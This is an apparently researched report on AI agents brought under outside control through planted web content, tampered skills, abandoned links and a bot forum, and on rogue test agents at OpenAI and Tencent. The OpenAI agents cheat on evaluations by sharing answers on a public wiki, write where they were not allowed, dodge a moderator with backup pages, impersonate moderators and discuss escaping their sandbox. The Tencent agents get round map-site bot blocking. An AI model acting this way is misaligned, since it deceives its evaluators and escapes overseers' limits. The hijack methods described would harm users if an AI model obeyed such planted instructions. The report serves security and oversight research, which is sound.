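### An assistant that checks its list every half hour

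Both demonstrations involved OpenClaw, the agent that the unauthorised Cline release installed on developers' machines. Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in late 2025 as an open-source assistant that runs on the user's computer, where it can manage a calendar, browse the web, answer messages and run commands. By default, it also goes through a list of routine tasks every 30 minutes without being asked, a feature known as the heartbeat.

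McCauley, Schulz and colleagues demonstrated an attack on OpenClaw in *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw*, published on 3 February 2026 for the security company HiddenLayer. A user asked OpenClaw to summarise a web page that contained planted instructions. The agent then visited the researchers' server every half hour for new tasks and carried them out. In one task, it handed over the access keys that the user had stored for other services.

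The attack relied on several of OpenClaw's defaults. The agent could run commands without asking its user, and those commands weren't confined to a safe part of the computer unless the user had turned that protection on. The agent could also edit the files that supplied its standing instructions, so the planted text outlasted the conversation in which it arrived. The heartbeat then kept the agent returning to the page. McCauley and colleagues describe one working attack and give no success rate, so it's hard to say how often the same page would have worked on other people's agents.

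HiddenLayer reports receiving no reply from OpenClaw's developers. The program already warned users during installation that it was insecure, but it kept the unsafe settings. The developers quickly fixed a different flaw that let a malicious web page take over the user's computer, but about a third of the OpenClaw servers that HiddenLayer found exposed to the internet were running versions older than that fix. MITRE (2026) listed HiddenLayer's demonstration under command and control in its investigation of OpenClaw.

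### Three agents under one operator

In March, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had three hijacked agents receiving instructions from one server. *Agent Commander*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes how hijacked agents regularly check the server for new tasks. OpenClaw connected to it after receiving an email, with no action by its user. Kimi Claw connected after its user asked it to analyse a document, and NanoClaw connected after visiting a website.

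The orders were in ordinary language. For example, Rehberger asked OpenClaw to open an Outlook inbox, take a screenshot and upload it, and the agent worked out the steps. The three agents came from different makers, but the post calls them variants, so its results may not carry over to agents with a different design.

Each attack needed an agent that could act on a schedule. The OpenClaw attack also required the user to have set the agent up to respond to incoming email. Success also depended on the model, and many users run the heartbeat on a cheaper one that is easier to fool. NanoClaw fell back by default on what Rehberger thought was a very old Claude model, and attacking it was easy. Claude Opus 4.6 caught more attempts, but Rehberger found reliable ways past it after some testing.

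Control over the agents was unreliable. One OpenClaw agent noticed the planted instructions while summarising its notes for the day. Another hijacked agent began ignoring them entirely after a while, and sometimes an agent carried out only some of them. The bots of 2009 ran any command that matched their pattern. A hijacker can ask far more of an AI agent, but can't be sure that it will finish the task or even start it.

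Rehberger reports no response to this work from any of the three makers, and has not released the tool widely. By then, OpenClaw's developers had fixed hundreds of other security flaws within a few weeks. Such fixes may close particular entry points, but a personal assistant still needs to read email and act on a schedule.

### Whose server it was

In both demonstrations, the researchers used planted content only to recruit the agent, and sent every later instruction from a server they ran. This was conventional command and control, except that the controlled system was an AI agent. A defender who noticed the agent's half-hourly visits could have the server blocked or shut down in the usual way.

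An agent that took its instructions from a popular forum would be harder to cut off, for the same reasons as malware controlled through Twitter. Neither demonstration tested this. Both show that an agent will return for new instructions, but not that anyone has controlled a group of hijacked agents through public posts. Rehberger expects future hijacked agents to check in less often and occasionally use dead drops.

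Criminals have already used a public page to give instructions to AI agents. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, found two malicious add-ons for OpenClaw that posed as assistants for financial traders. The add-ons directed agents to a page on a public text-sharing site, which gave instructions for installing a program that steals data from Macs. Once installed, the program contacted its own servers and no longer needed the agent. Whoever wrote the page could presumably have changed the instructions for later agents, but an agent that had already followed them had no reason to return.

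### A link rewritten after the inspection

These add-ons, called skills, are bundles of written instructions, sometimes with small programs attached. An agent gives the instructions roughly the same authority as a request from its user. People share skills through public marketplaces, and several security companies offer scanners that check them.

The security company AIR reported on 22 June 2026, in an account by Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo, that its own test skill had passed every scanner the company tried and reached about 26,000 agents. The skill offered to build a web page for the user's brand with Stitch, a design tool from Google. For setup instructions, it referred the agent to a website whose address looked like Google's but belonged to AIR. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) later compared AIR's account with the records that the experiment had left on GitHub.

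AIR submitted the skill to a GitHub collection that held 156 skills and had about 36,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects to show approval. The collection's maintainers accepted it after a few days, according to The Hacker News (2026), so the new skill appeared to share the collection's popularity. AIR then ran an Instagram advert aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers.

At this stage the link led to Google's real documentation. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page behind the link with instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else.

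AIR counted agents by the addresses that came back. If the figure is right, 26,000 agents obeyed the rewritten page, which is much stronger evidence of control than 26,000 downloads would be. But it's unclear how many of them had read the page before AIR changed it. The count would also include agents that first used the skill after the change, and those agents were subject only to ordinary one-time steering. The Hacker News doesn't explain how AIR counted a person with several agents or an agent that reported twice.

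Nobody outside AIR has confirmed the figure or the company's claim that it could have taken full control of every agent. AIR was about to launch a marketplace of vetted skills, so it had a commercial reason to publicise a large figure and a broad claim. How much control it could have taken would have depended on what each agent could access. But the agents belonged to real users, some with corporate accounts, whereas Li and colleagues had kept real shoppers out of their refrigerator experiment.

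The scanners AIR tested, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA, examined the files in the skill but not the page those files pointed to. Another report suggests that a scanner can also detect the link and misjudge it. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), dated 23 April, assesses a skill with the same name and link as AIR's. It mentions the link but describes the address as the vendor's own, calls the download a standard setup procedure and rates the skill safe. Checking who owned the address could have flagged the skill that day, before AIR had rewritten anything.

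Hoppe argues that a human reviewer would have had little chance of detecting the problem either. Every instruction in the skill would have suited an honest add-on for a new product whose documentation changes often. Only the address was wrong, and a reviewer would have needed to know the real address of Google's Stitch to notice.

The collection's maintainers seem to have done nothing about the skill afterwards. Hoppe found the file still there on 23 September, three months after AIR publicly explained what it was. By then the danger depended on what AIR put on its website and whether it kept paying for the address.

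Other scanners might have caught other skills, but users can't easily tell which scanner to believe. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* cites research in which seven major scanners agreed on fewer than one in 500 of the items that any of them flagged. CraftedSignal summarises an analysis of 238,180 skills in which the strictest scanner failed 41.93% and the most lenient failed 3.79%, so at least one of those scanners must be wrong about a large number of skills.

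### Criminals who waited

Criminals were changing skills after approval too. In August 2026, the security company Zenity described copies of genuine skills on skills.sh, a public registry run by the software company Vercel. The copies' names were easy to confuse with the originals'. According to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*, the copies stayed harmless while they gained installations and a good reputation, and the attackers later added instructions to find passwords and access keys and send them to the attackers' servers.

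One group of these skills had more than 1.7 million installations. That total counts every download, so a person who installed several of the skills is counted several times, and the number of victims must be lower, possibly much lower. Zenity, which sells protection for AI agents, also says that one malicious skill reached 250,000 machines, but that doesn't mean the skill stole from all of them.

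Here the attackers changed the skill itself, whereas AIR changed only a page that the skill linked to. A marketplace can compare a skill with the version it approved and rescan it whenever it changes, but it can't do this for an outside page unless it has saved a copy. Zenity (2026) therefore runs skills in a contained environment and observes what the agent does. This should catch a link that already leads somewhere harmful, but AIR's link led to genuine documentation when scanners checked it, so a test run that day would probably have found nothing either.

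TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Vercel and Microsoft removed the malicious skills Zenity had found. Users who had installed one still had to delete it themselves. ClawHub, the main marketplace for OpenClaw, added two scanners after researchers reported malicious skills there in February, but Unit 42 still found five malicious skills available in the months up to May, including the two aimed at traders. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts behind them.

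### Names that nobody owns

AIR had to build a skill, get it accepted and advertise it. A stranger can sometimes skip these steps because a trusted page already points to an address that nobody owns.

Some websites publish a file called llms.txt, a short guide to the site for language models, with links to its most useful pages. A longer version is called llms-full.txt. Researchers at an Israeli start-up scanned 6,214 websites belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms, and found 8,265 of these files. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) reports that 120 of the files, each on a different site, pointed to at least one unregistered software package or domain name.

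Domain names are rented, so if a company closes a product and stops paying for its web address, anyone can register that address. Every existing link to it then leads to the new owner. Package registries such as npm generally give an unused name to whoever claims it first. A company whose file contains the name may not hear that someone else has claimed it. Hertz, one of the researchers, told reporters that the original instruction can be entirely harmless and that "the danger comes later" (quoted in the comments on Schneier on Security).

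To see whether anyone would act on such references, the researchers registered a few of the names and published packages that contacted their server when run. The first machine contacted the server within an hour. This alone is weak evidence that anyone had acted on the references, because security companies routinely download and run new packages to check them. But TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*, published on 30 August, attributes installations inside corporate networks to coding agents.

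These agents took one action, and the experiment did not test whether they would come back. However, the new owner of a package name can publish further versions, and so could repeatedly change any project that installs updates automatically.

The files seem to get few readers. According to Common Crawl, the largest study of llms.txt covered 137,210 domains, 28% of which had one. Search Engine Journal reports that only about 1,100 of roughly 38,000 valid files received any requests, and that coding agents made 10% of those requests. An abandoned reference in a typical llms.txt file may therefore go years without harming anyone. The files on the 120 sites were less typical because they belonged to large companies whose documentation a coding agent has good reason to consult.

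Skills have the same problem. In later work that AIR called SkillJacking, the company found 925 skills that relied on dead links and registered those links. *Partnering with Air*, an announcement by AIR's investor Sequoia Capital, says that about 134,000 agents had installed these skills and that AIR took control of those agents. The announcement doesn't describe what the agents did, and AIR could own a link that an agent might follow without controlling the agent.

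An address can also change hands when a GitHub user changes username. The old username becomes available, and someone else can claim it and recreate the project at the old address. The analysis that CraftedSignal summarises found 121 skills that depended on seven projects vulnerable to this. The most popular of these skills had a little over 2,000 downloads, a small number compared with the other figures here.

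Programmers often put an invented web address in an example, and someone may turn out to own that address. Ahmed (2026), in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*, describes placeholder addresses that appeared in 359,000 files on GitHub and in 349 skills. The security company Manifold Security found that they were sending some visitors to scam pages. The scammers were presumably targeting people, but an agent that treated the example as a real address and visited it would have reached the same pages.

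### A forum for agents

Moltbook combines many of these weaknesses on one site. It opened in January 2026 as a Reddit-like forum where AI agents write the posts and people may only watch. By early February it had more than 1.5 million registered agents and over half a million posts and comments, according to McCauley and colleagues. These figures imply that roughly two-thirds or more of the accounts had never posted or commented.

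Agents return to Moltbook by design. As Willison noted when the site opened, the skill for joining it told an OpenClaw agent to fetch a page of instructions from Moltbook every four hours or more and follow them. The agent's user had agreed to this. Anyone who controlled that page, whether the site's owner or an intruder, could have given new instructions to every agent that kept to the routine. The page was meant only to get agents to read and post, but it allowed standing control without an injection.

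Ordinary contributors can't edit the instruction page, but they can write posts that agents will read on their next visit. McCauley and colleagues thought this made Moltbook a "nearly perfect distributed botnet service", because one effective post in a popular part of the forum might reach a huge number of agents at once.

Keane classified about 10% of Moltbook items as injection attempts. At that rate, an agent reading twenty items per visit would encounter an average of two. Actual exposure would be less even, because agents don't read at random.

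However, Keane only counted text, which can't show whether any agent obeyed it. McCauley and colleagues did not test their prediction on the forum either. Their attack shows that an OpenClaw agent with default settings could follow a planted instruction, so it would be surprising if none ever did on Moltbook. But the agents there ran on different models with different permissions, and Rehberger's hijacked agents were unreliable even when a skilled operator directed them. A single post seems unlikely to have taken over a million agents, though one might have redirected a few hundred without anyone noticing.

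Identifying who wrote a post would also have been difficult. Moltbook couldn't verify that an account belonged to an agent, so a person could join and write posts to manipulate the agents there. Researchers also found that anyone could access the site's database, including the secret keys that agents used to log in. With those keys, a stranger could have posted as any agent on the forum, including one that other agents trusted.

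Agents can return to the same public page without a forum of their own. *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (Townsend, 2026) describes one case, in which OpenAI's agents made thousands of edits to a small German wiki.

### Trust given once

In nearly all of these cases, somebody made a decision that was reasonable at the time. A user asked an agent to join a forum, a scanner passed a skill whose link led to Google's documentation, and a company listed a package that it may have meant to publish. The decision still applied after somebody else changed the content or acquired the right to change it. Checking the original skill again would have helped little in the AIR case, because its files were the same in September as when the collection accepted them.

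One remedy is for the agent to use a saved copy of whatever the user approved. This would have stopped AIR's switch, but it would also leave agents with outdated instructions for products that change often, which are the products they most need to check a live page for. Locking an add-on to one version isn't always reliable either. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reports a flaw in four major coding agents that could let an attacker replace a trusted add-on even when the user had locked its version.

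McCauley and colleagues propose that an agent should be unable to change its own standing instructions, skills or tools without the user's approval. This rule would have blocked the step that made their OpenClaw agent keep returning to their server. But it would not have protected an agent on Moltbook, because the user had already approved the visits and would not be asked to approve anything when someone rewrote the page.

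## The German wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board

In May and June 2026, unreleased agents that OpenAI was training or testing filled a small German-language wiki with messages for one another. No outside attacker was involved, so the case doesn't count as command and control. It is included here because the agents acted on messages they read on public pages. The agents on Moltbook visited that forum because their users had agreed to it, but nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted these agents to use the wiki.

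### Six weeks on a dormant site

The site, DSEWiki, is a 25-year-old wiki for software developers that anyone can edit. Most reports call it German because of its language, but *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen* (Cornelißen, 2026) places it in Graz, Austria. It had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years.

Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, investigated the agents' activity on the German wiki with Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen. They published their findings on collusion.wiki in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. OpenAI had intended the agents to be able to read the internet but not write to it, and the agents found a way around that limit.

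Most of the dates below come from the four researchers. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) adds the moderator's first clean-up and the size of the June surge.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents tried to edit a public wiki, the earliest attempt in the researchers' timeline |
| 24 May | Agents began posting on DSEWiki, at first mainly lists of links |
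| 2 June | A moderator noticed the posts and cleaned them up |
| 16 June | Activity jumped, and agents made about 13,000 edits within a week |
| 19 June | Agents began making backup copies to escape the moderator |
| 21 June | Internet addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki |
| 22 June | The edits stopped |
| 26 June | Thirty-three addresses linked to OpenAI visited |
| 1–2 July | Agents made a last burst of edits on a different topic |
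| Late August | The four researchers found the wiki |
| 4 September | They published their report |

About half of the agents chose names that suggested a connection with OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", according to Seetharaman and Satter's *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Anyone can choose such a name, but the wiki also publicly logs its visitors' internet addresses, which gave the researchers stronger evidence. About 98.5% of the agents' edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI and many other companies use, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. The visits from OpenAI's own addresses strengthened the case, and the day after publication the company confirmed that its agents had used wiki sites as "impromptu message boards", in the words of Reuters' *OpenAI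 acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

Why the agents stopped on 22 June is less certain. The researchers infer that OpenAI found the wiki on 21 June and intervened, which seems likely, although the agents' tasks could also have ended on schedule. Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks" before September, which might mean August rather than June. Both accounts could be right if some staff saw the wiki in June and senior people heard about it later. OpenAI didn't say in its statement when it had found out, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, and its silence over the summer led to calls for disclosure rules.

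Some of the agents were editing the wiki again nine days after 22 June, so whatever happened that day did not permanently cut them off from it.

### Why the counts differ

Most reports give totals between 15,000 and 18,000, which differ mainly because they count different things. The researchers' figure of about 18,000 posts covers all the sites in their original report. DSEWiki alone had roughly 17,000, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Seetharaman and Satter reported "more than 15,000" edits there, which is consistent with 17,000. ICTbusiness mixes the two counts, placing all 18,000 posts on DSEWiki and then giving nearly 17,000 as the number of edits identified there. Cornelißen gives a lower count of 13,400, which is close to the total for the busiest week alone.

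These figures may overstate the number of separate messages, since an agent's five changes to one page count as five edits. They also omit some messages, because DSEWiki reliably keeps only edits longer than 64 characters and another site the agents used keeps only those longer than 100, so some deleted pages cannot be recovered.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many agents took part. The posts carried 3,700 different self-chosen names, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, but an agent could have used several names or shared one with other agents. An agent that read the pages without posting would have left no name.

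### Answers for the agents behind

The agents had to look up facts on the web under time limits. Each agent received a series of questions, usually five. In one example from the researchers' report, the agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question. It then had more than 43 minutes to wait, during which it could think, search and run experiments but didn't know what the next question would be. From the second question onwards, an agent might have only 65 seconds to answer.

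The waiting time was therefore much more useful to an agent that knew what was coming. For example, an agent on the third question in a series about construction workers' wages could post the questions and its answers. Another agent just starting the same series could read them while it waited and then reply within seconds. Larsen says in a summary quoted in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the agents shared answers partly by sending "lookahead parties". This apparently means that some agents reached the questions first and reported them to the agents behind.

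In late May, the agents mostly posted links to useful sources. From 16 June, they wrote to one another directly, asking for answers and pooling their results. They also shared ways to get around their restrictions. Some tried to work out which questions they would get, and some set up signals to find out when OpenAI would end their runs.

Some kinds of message affected later agents more than others. A list of links works much like a good search result, and the agent still has to find the answer. A posted answer replaces the search. An agent with about a minute to respond has little time to check it, so a wrong answer could easily have passed from one agent to the next. An agent that replied to a request for help spent time on someone else's question because of a stranger's message on a public page.

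The clearest example of one message affecting another agent comes from 20 June, when an agent posted a way round a network restriction. Fourteen minutes later, another agent wrote that it had used the method successfully. The second agent may have been wrong that it worked, but it had evidently read the post and tried to act on it.

The researchers conclude that the wiki let agents use others' work to cheat on their task, and the agents' posts make that hard to doubt. But the posts alone can't show how many questions an agent got right only because of something it had read.

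Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge academic who reviewed some of the messages, told Seetharaman and Satter that they resembled an underground network "hell-bent on achieving a task or mission". The comparison fits the agents' persistence, but it may suggest a larger shared purpose than the evidence supports, since most of what the agents reportedly did could have helped them score better on their questions. OpenAI classed the episode as misalignment, which Nolan explains as an AI system failing to follow human intentions.

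These messages did not need the wording of a typical prompt injection. A page of wage statistics doesn't have to include a command to disregard earlier instructions, because its answers already help the model with its task. The phrase search by Khodayari and colleagues would have missed such a page even if their archive had included it.

### One moderator and 13,000 edits

Someone noticed the agents' posts long before any researcher did. The moderator first cleaned up the wiki nine days after the posts began, but the agents kept editing it. In the week from 16 June, they averaged more than one edit a minute, day and night, on a site that had been getting about two edits a year.

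The moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. On 19 June, an agent noticed this and posted a warning that a deletion sweep "appears active alphabetically". It also named a copy of the page for other agents to use if the original disappeared. The copy's name began with three Zs, which put it near the end of the moderator's list. Agents then made more copies named the same way.

These copies only had to last a short time to be useful. In the researchers' example, the first question and the wait after it took about an hour, so a page that stayed up for an afternoon could have helped several rounds of agents. To prevent this, the moderator would have needed to remove each page within minutes, but agents were adding text faster than a volunteer could reasonably read it.

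The copies would have been much less useful without the warning, because other agents had to know where to look next. Malware authors had to write such fallbacks into the code in advance, as with the "upd4t3" bot and HAMMERTOSS. On DSEWiki, an agent could respond to the deletions as they happened by writing a sentence other agents would understand. However, an agent that arrived after the warning was gone would have needed another way to find the copy.

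Some agents also impersonated the site's moderators, which could have made real moderators' notices harder to trust. Others tried to tamper with the website. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, considered this an attempted hack, but OpenAI disputed that description.

The wiki's edit history preserved much of the text of the pages the moderator deleted, and the researchers used it to rebuild them. The moderator still had new pages to remove until the agents stopped on 22 June.

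### How the researchers found the wiki

After OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, Von Arx and colleagues looked for traces that other agents might have left on the open internet. They asked Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, what kinds of site such agents might be able to write to. Its suggestions included early wikis, and the researchers used a script to investigate each kind of site. According to Mowshowitz, researchers also asked Sol, one of OpenAI's models, where it would look for a message board if it went rogue.

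Asking a model was a sensible way to search because models trained on similar text may well suggest similar places, and copies of the same model are even more likely to. This could also help explain how so many separate agents ended up on one obscure wiki. Willison offers another explanation, as a guess that only OpenAI could confirm. If agents that used the wiki got better scores, training could have reinforced the habit until new agents went to the site without having to discover it. This would not explain how the first agents found the wiki, but their attempt to edit a different wiki on 11 May suggests that they tried several sites.

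Once the researchers had found the wiki, the agents were easy to recognise. They posted faster than people can, concentrated on the sort of technical questions AI companies use in tests, and called themselves and one another agents. The wiki also had little human activity that could be mistaken for theirs. The researchers removed personal information and nearly all the human edits, then published a copy of the agents' posts so that others could check their conclusions. Readers therefore depend on the researchers' judgement about which edits came from agents, though the risk of serious error seems small on such a quiet site.

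The researchers could see only what the agents had written on public pages. They had no access to the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, which OpenAI keeps internal. They could see that an agent had made a backup copy, but not what it had considered first or whether it knew OpenAI would object. They also couldn't tell whether the agents were being trained or being tested.

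This matters for Willison's theory because a successful trick during training can change how the model behaves in later runs, while a model being tested normally stays the same. In a test, each new agent would have had to find the wiki for itself or follow a trail left by other agents.

### More sites within days

Other people found more sites within hours of the report's publication. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German researcher, gave the published data to an AI agent and told it to search the web for the odd names and repeated phrases in the posts. Wiedermann-Möller belongs to Swarmchasers, a volunteer group that soon said it had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Von Arx and colleagues added 10 sites to their own report. On 9 September, Nolan (2026) gave a third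 figure, at least 12, in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. These lists probably overlap a good deal, so adding the figures would overstate the total.

The finds varied in size and in what they showed:

- **A high-school chemistry wiki:** Agents made close to 30 edits between May and July on a site that a teacher had built, leaving links to help one another with tasks.
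- **Text-sharing sites:** Agents exchanged more than 100 messages while working on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa.
- **A Vanderbilt University statistics page:** Agents left queries about crime data in a log that anyone could read.

The first two were message boards like DSEWiki, though far smaller. The Vanderbilt log is evidence that agents had been active, but Nolan doesn't report that other agents got information from it, so it may not have served as a message board.

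Most of the sites on the Swarmchasers' list had only a few posts. Volunteers could read the posts but usually couldn't tell which company had run the agents, and nobody had independently confirmed much of the list. Axios reported on 10 September that OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. Some of the other finds may have another source, since searching for an odd name or phrase can also bring up people quoting the original posts. The same method would miss agents that wrote less distinctively.

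Still, Slade Byrd told Nolan that the new finds pointed to activity before and after the period the original report covered. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, a report for the research organisation Transluce, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) dated the earliest firm traces of similar activity to 6 March 2026, with weaker evidence from November 2025.

In October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that OpenAI's agents had also tried to edit Wikipedia pages. Agents that were probably OpenAI's had written notes about their tasks in a public note-taking tool that Wikimedia hosts. The foundation found no sign that these notes had led to coordination (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*). Evidently, a public page that agents write on does not always become a message board. The DSEWiki page became one when other agents found it,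 understood what it was for and added to it.

### The message board inside OpenAI

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July also had a message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published in August by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Those agents were taking a hacking test, whereas the wiki agents had ordinary questions to look up, and Von Arx and colleagues believe that the two groups were distinct. The July board was inside a software store that OpenAI ran for its own agents, so the public could not find it in a search, post a message there or ask a website to remove one. Outside researchers could study it only because OpenAI gave them access. METR's investigators had about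 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, evidence that was missing for the wiki. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent, which is stronger evidence of agents directing one another than the wiki posts provide.

DSEWiki was open to anyone who found it. A person could have chosen a name like "OpenAIResearcher" and posted a false answer or a new instruction, and an agent with 65 seconds left might have used it. The public log would have recorded the person's IP address, but an agent in a hurry would have had little reason to check the log. Researchers have since left their own text for a different group of agents, which ran on Tencent Cloud.

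## Researchers who left hidden text for agents running on Tencent Cloud

In October 2026, members of Swarmchasers, the volunteer group that had traced agents to other websites after the wiki report, found a new group of agents that was still running. The volunteers hid a message where the agents would read it, and some of the agents replied. Eicher, Elasky and colleagues (2026) write in *We found a Chinese fleet* that, as far as they know, this was the first time an outside party had communicated with a running fleet of rogue agents, which they define as agents that act outside their intended scope or complete a task in unintended ways.

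### Which gate people use at the zoo

Between 28 September and 8 October, the agents tried to look up everyday facts about places in China on Amap, Alibaba's map service. A typical question was which entrance to a zoo most people navigate to. Amap blocks automated visitors. The agents tried many ways around this, and a few returned data. For Chengdu Zoo, 71% of visitors chose the north gate, according to FintecDaily's *腾讯云被曝出现智能体越界事件，偷偷爬了高德11天* (2026).

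Eicher and colleagues count more than 2,600 attempts. The Straits Times' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* (2026) puts the group's figure at 2,818 and reports that most attempts failed or returned nothing useful. FintecDaily also mentions over 35,000 related requests, perhaps because one attempt can trigger several. Downing's *AI agent fleet likely from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data* (2026) reports that the busiest day was 4 October, with 1,810 scans. At most 14 agents were working at once.

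The researchers had met at a hackathon on 3 October to build tools for analysing the Hugging Face attack, according to FintecDaily. One of them already had a program that monitored a public website-scanning service, and it showed that Amap had become the most scanned site there. The team published a preliminary report on 4 October, while the agents were still active.

### A mailbox for agents

The agents had been storing results in online inboxes that the researchers could read. After the preliminary report came out, a message in one of these inboxes seemed to confirm that agents had found it. They may have come across the report while searching for Amap data, since few other pages would have matched their task so closely.

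The researchers then added text to the report that human readers couldn't see but an agent's browsing tool would retrieve. It advertised a service that would forward agents' requests for web data to another agent that could operate a computer. The researchers actually ran the service themselves, with the help of a Claude agent, so they could question whoever wrote in. According to FintecDaily, they thought the idea was far-fetched, but ten messages had arrived by the next morning.

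Ten messages may have come from fewer than ten agents. Agents that read the text and ignored it left no trace in the mailbox, so the response rate cannot be calculated. About two-thirds of the recorded attempts were on 4 October, so the text probably reached the agents after most of their work was done. A person who inspected the page's code could also have sent a message as a joke, but would have had to imitate the agents' peculiar questions about map entrances.

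The researchers asked the agents about their tasks, their environment and their operator. They published part of one exchange, in Chinese on the night of 7 October, in which they asked an agent which model it was and whether it was in contact with other agents. The agent replied within seven minutes but answered neither question. It said it was an automated research agent whose operator was checking how many entrances Amap listed for a scenic spot.

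The researchers replied after 82 minutes with the data the agent wanted. They also asked about the system it was running on, telling it to leave out passwords and other secrets. The agent confirmed that their count of six entrances matched what it had found through another channel. It said it was running in a restricted Tencent environment without a direct internet connection, but refused to give details of its programs and network settings "for security reasons".

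According to FintecDaily, at least one other agent thought it was in a test, while others thought they were answering a user's question. Several insisted that they were working alone.

The researchers could reach these agents just by editing their own web page, without a password, access to Tencent's servers or help from the agents' operator. At least one agent came back to the mailbox after its first message, so the researchers could have sent it different instructions each time. This is close to ongoing control, though only while the agent's task lasted.

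The researchers offered the agent help with a task it already had rather than trying to give it a new one. The agent accepted the help and refused part of what they asked in return. The exchange is good evidence that outsiders can contact a running agent and get information from it, but much weaker evidence that they could have made it do something that conflicted with its task.

### Which answers could be checked

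An agent can be wrong about itself, or may repeat something it has just read. The researchers therefore had to compare its answers with evidence that didn't depend on its word:

| What agents said | Other evidence |
|---|---|
| They were looking up facts on Amap | The researchers had already recorded the agents' queries |
| They were running in a Tencent environment | Server addresses and a name in the agents' traffic pointed to Tencent |
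| They were in a test | Tencent later said it had been evaluating models |
| They were working alone | The researchers found no evidence of coordination |
| They were Claude | The researchers think this was probably a mistake |

The statement about Tencent is weaker evidence than it looks. Downing had reported hours before the exchange that a name in the agents' traffic pointed to Tencent's Hunyuan models. The agents had found the mailbox through a report about themselves, so the agent that made the statement could have learned of the connection there. The server addresses are better evidence, because all 17 of the agents' own inboxes that the researchers examined had been set up from Tencent Cloud servers in Hong Kong, according to 新浪网's *腾讯云回应AI智能体“越狱”探测高德地图* (2026).

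Some agents had labelled themselves "claude" before anyone wrote to them. FintecDaily accuses them of lying about their identity and says the researchers found their code closer in style to Hunyuan and GLM, another Chinese model. This evidence doesn't show that they lied, because models learn from text that includes other models' output and can give the wrong name without intending to deceive. Style may not be a reliable guide either, since Tencent says the models came from third parties and weren't Hunyuan. Tencent's statement doesn't establish which models they were.

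Eicher and colleagues call the group a fleet rather than a swarm because they found no evidence that its members coordinated in real time. On the German wiki, by contrast, collusion.wiki found agents asking one another for answers. The Tencent agents may have behaved alike simply because they had similar tasks and designs. Their denials are weak evidence, because an agent may be unable to tell whether others are running alongside it. The researchers saw only traces on public services, some of which delete their records after a while, so they could have missed private contact between agents.

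### What Tencent said

Tencent didn't officially answer the researchers' questions before they published the full report. FintecDaily cites an anonymous source close to the company who said that an evaluation team separate from Hunyuan had been testing how well other developers' models browse the web. The source said that Tencent had ended the project after the agents' activity became public, and that an internal review had found no evidence that the agents had broken into outside systems (Antipov, 2026, *ИИ-агенты Tencent начали искать входы в зоопарки, а закончили чужими API-ключами*).

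On 16 October, two days after the full report, Tencent Hunyuan confirmed on X that the activity came from evaluations of third-party models. It said that "some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior" (quoted in Amir, 2026). Tencent reported no evidence of deliberate targeting or coordination and said it was strengthening its network access controls and its monitoring of agents. The Straits Times said this appeared to be the first such incident that a major Chinese company had acknowledged. Alibaba declined to comment.

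Chinese coverage differs slightly. 韦 (2026), in *智能体试图绕过限制访问高德地图信息？*, reports that Tencent attributed the activity to the evaluations "rather than Tencent Cloud". The quoted phrase presumably refers to who was responsible, since there is strong evidence that the agents ran on Tencent's servers.

The last recorded activity was on 8 October, four days after the preliminary report. The source's account suggests that publicity ended the project, although the evaluation may have been nearly finished anyway. There is no sign that the conversations themselves stopped any agent.

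### Hidden text that identifies a visitor

Defenders have mostly used hidden text for the simpler purpose of finding out whether a visitor is an AI. The employers who plant lines in job adverts and the teachers who hide text in assignments both do this. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, built a more elaborate version, the LLM Agent Honeypot, to look for AI agents among hackers.

A honeypot is a decoy computer that its owner leaves easy to break into, to study the people and programs that try. Palisade added instructions and simple riddles to the text that an existing honeypot program sends back to intruders. An ordinary attack program follows a script and can't understand a riddle, while a person can but usually takes longer to reply. In Palisade's own tests, AI agents often responded in under about 1.5 seconds, so it looked for intruders that quickly followed the planted text.

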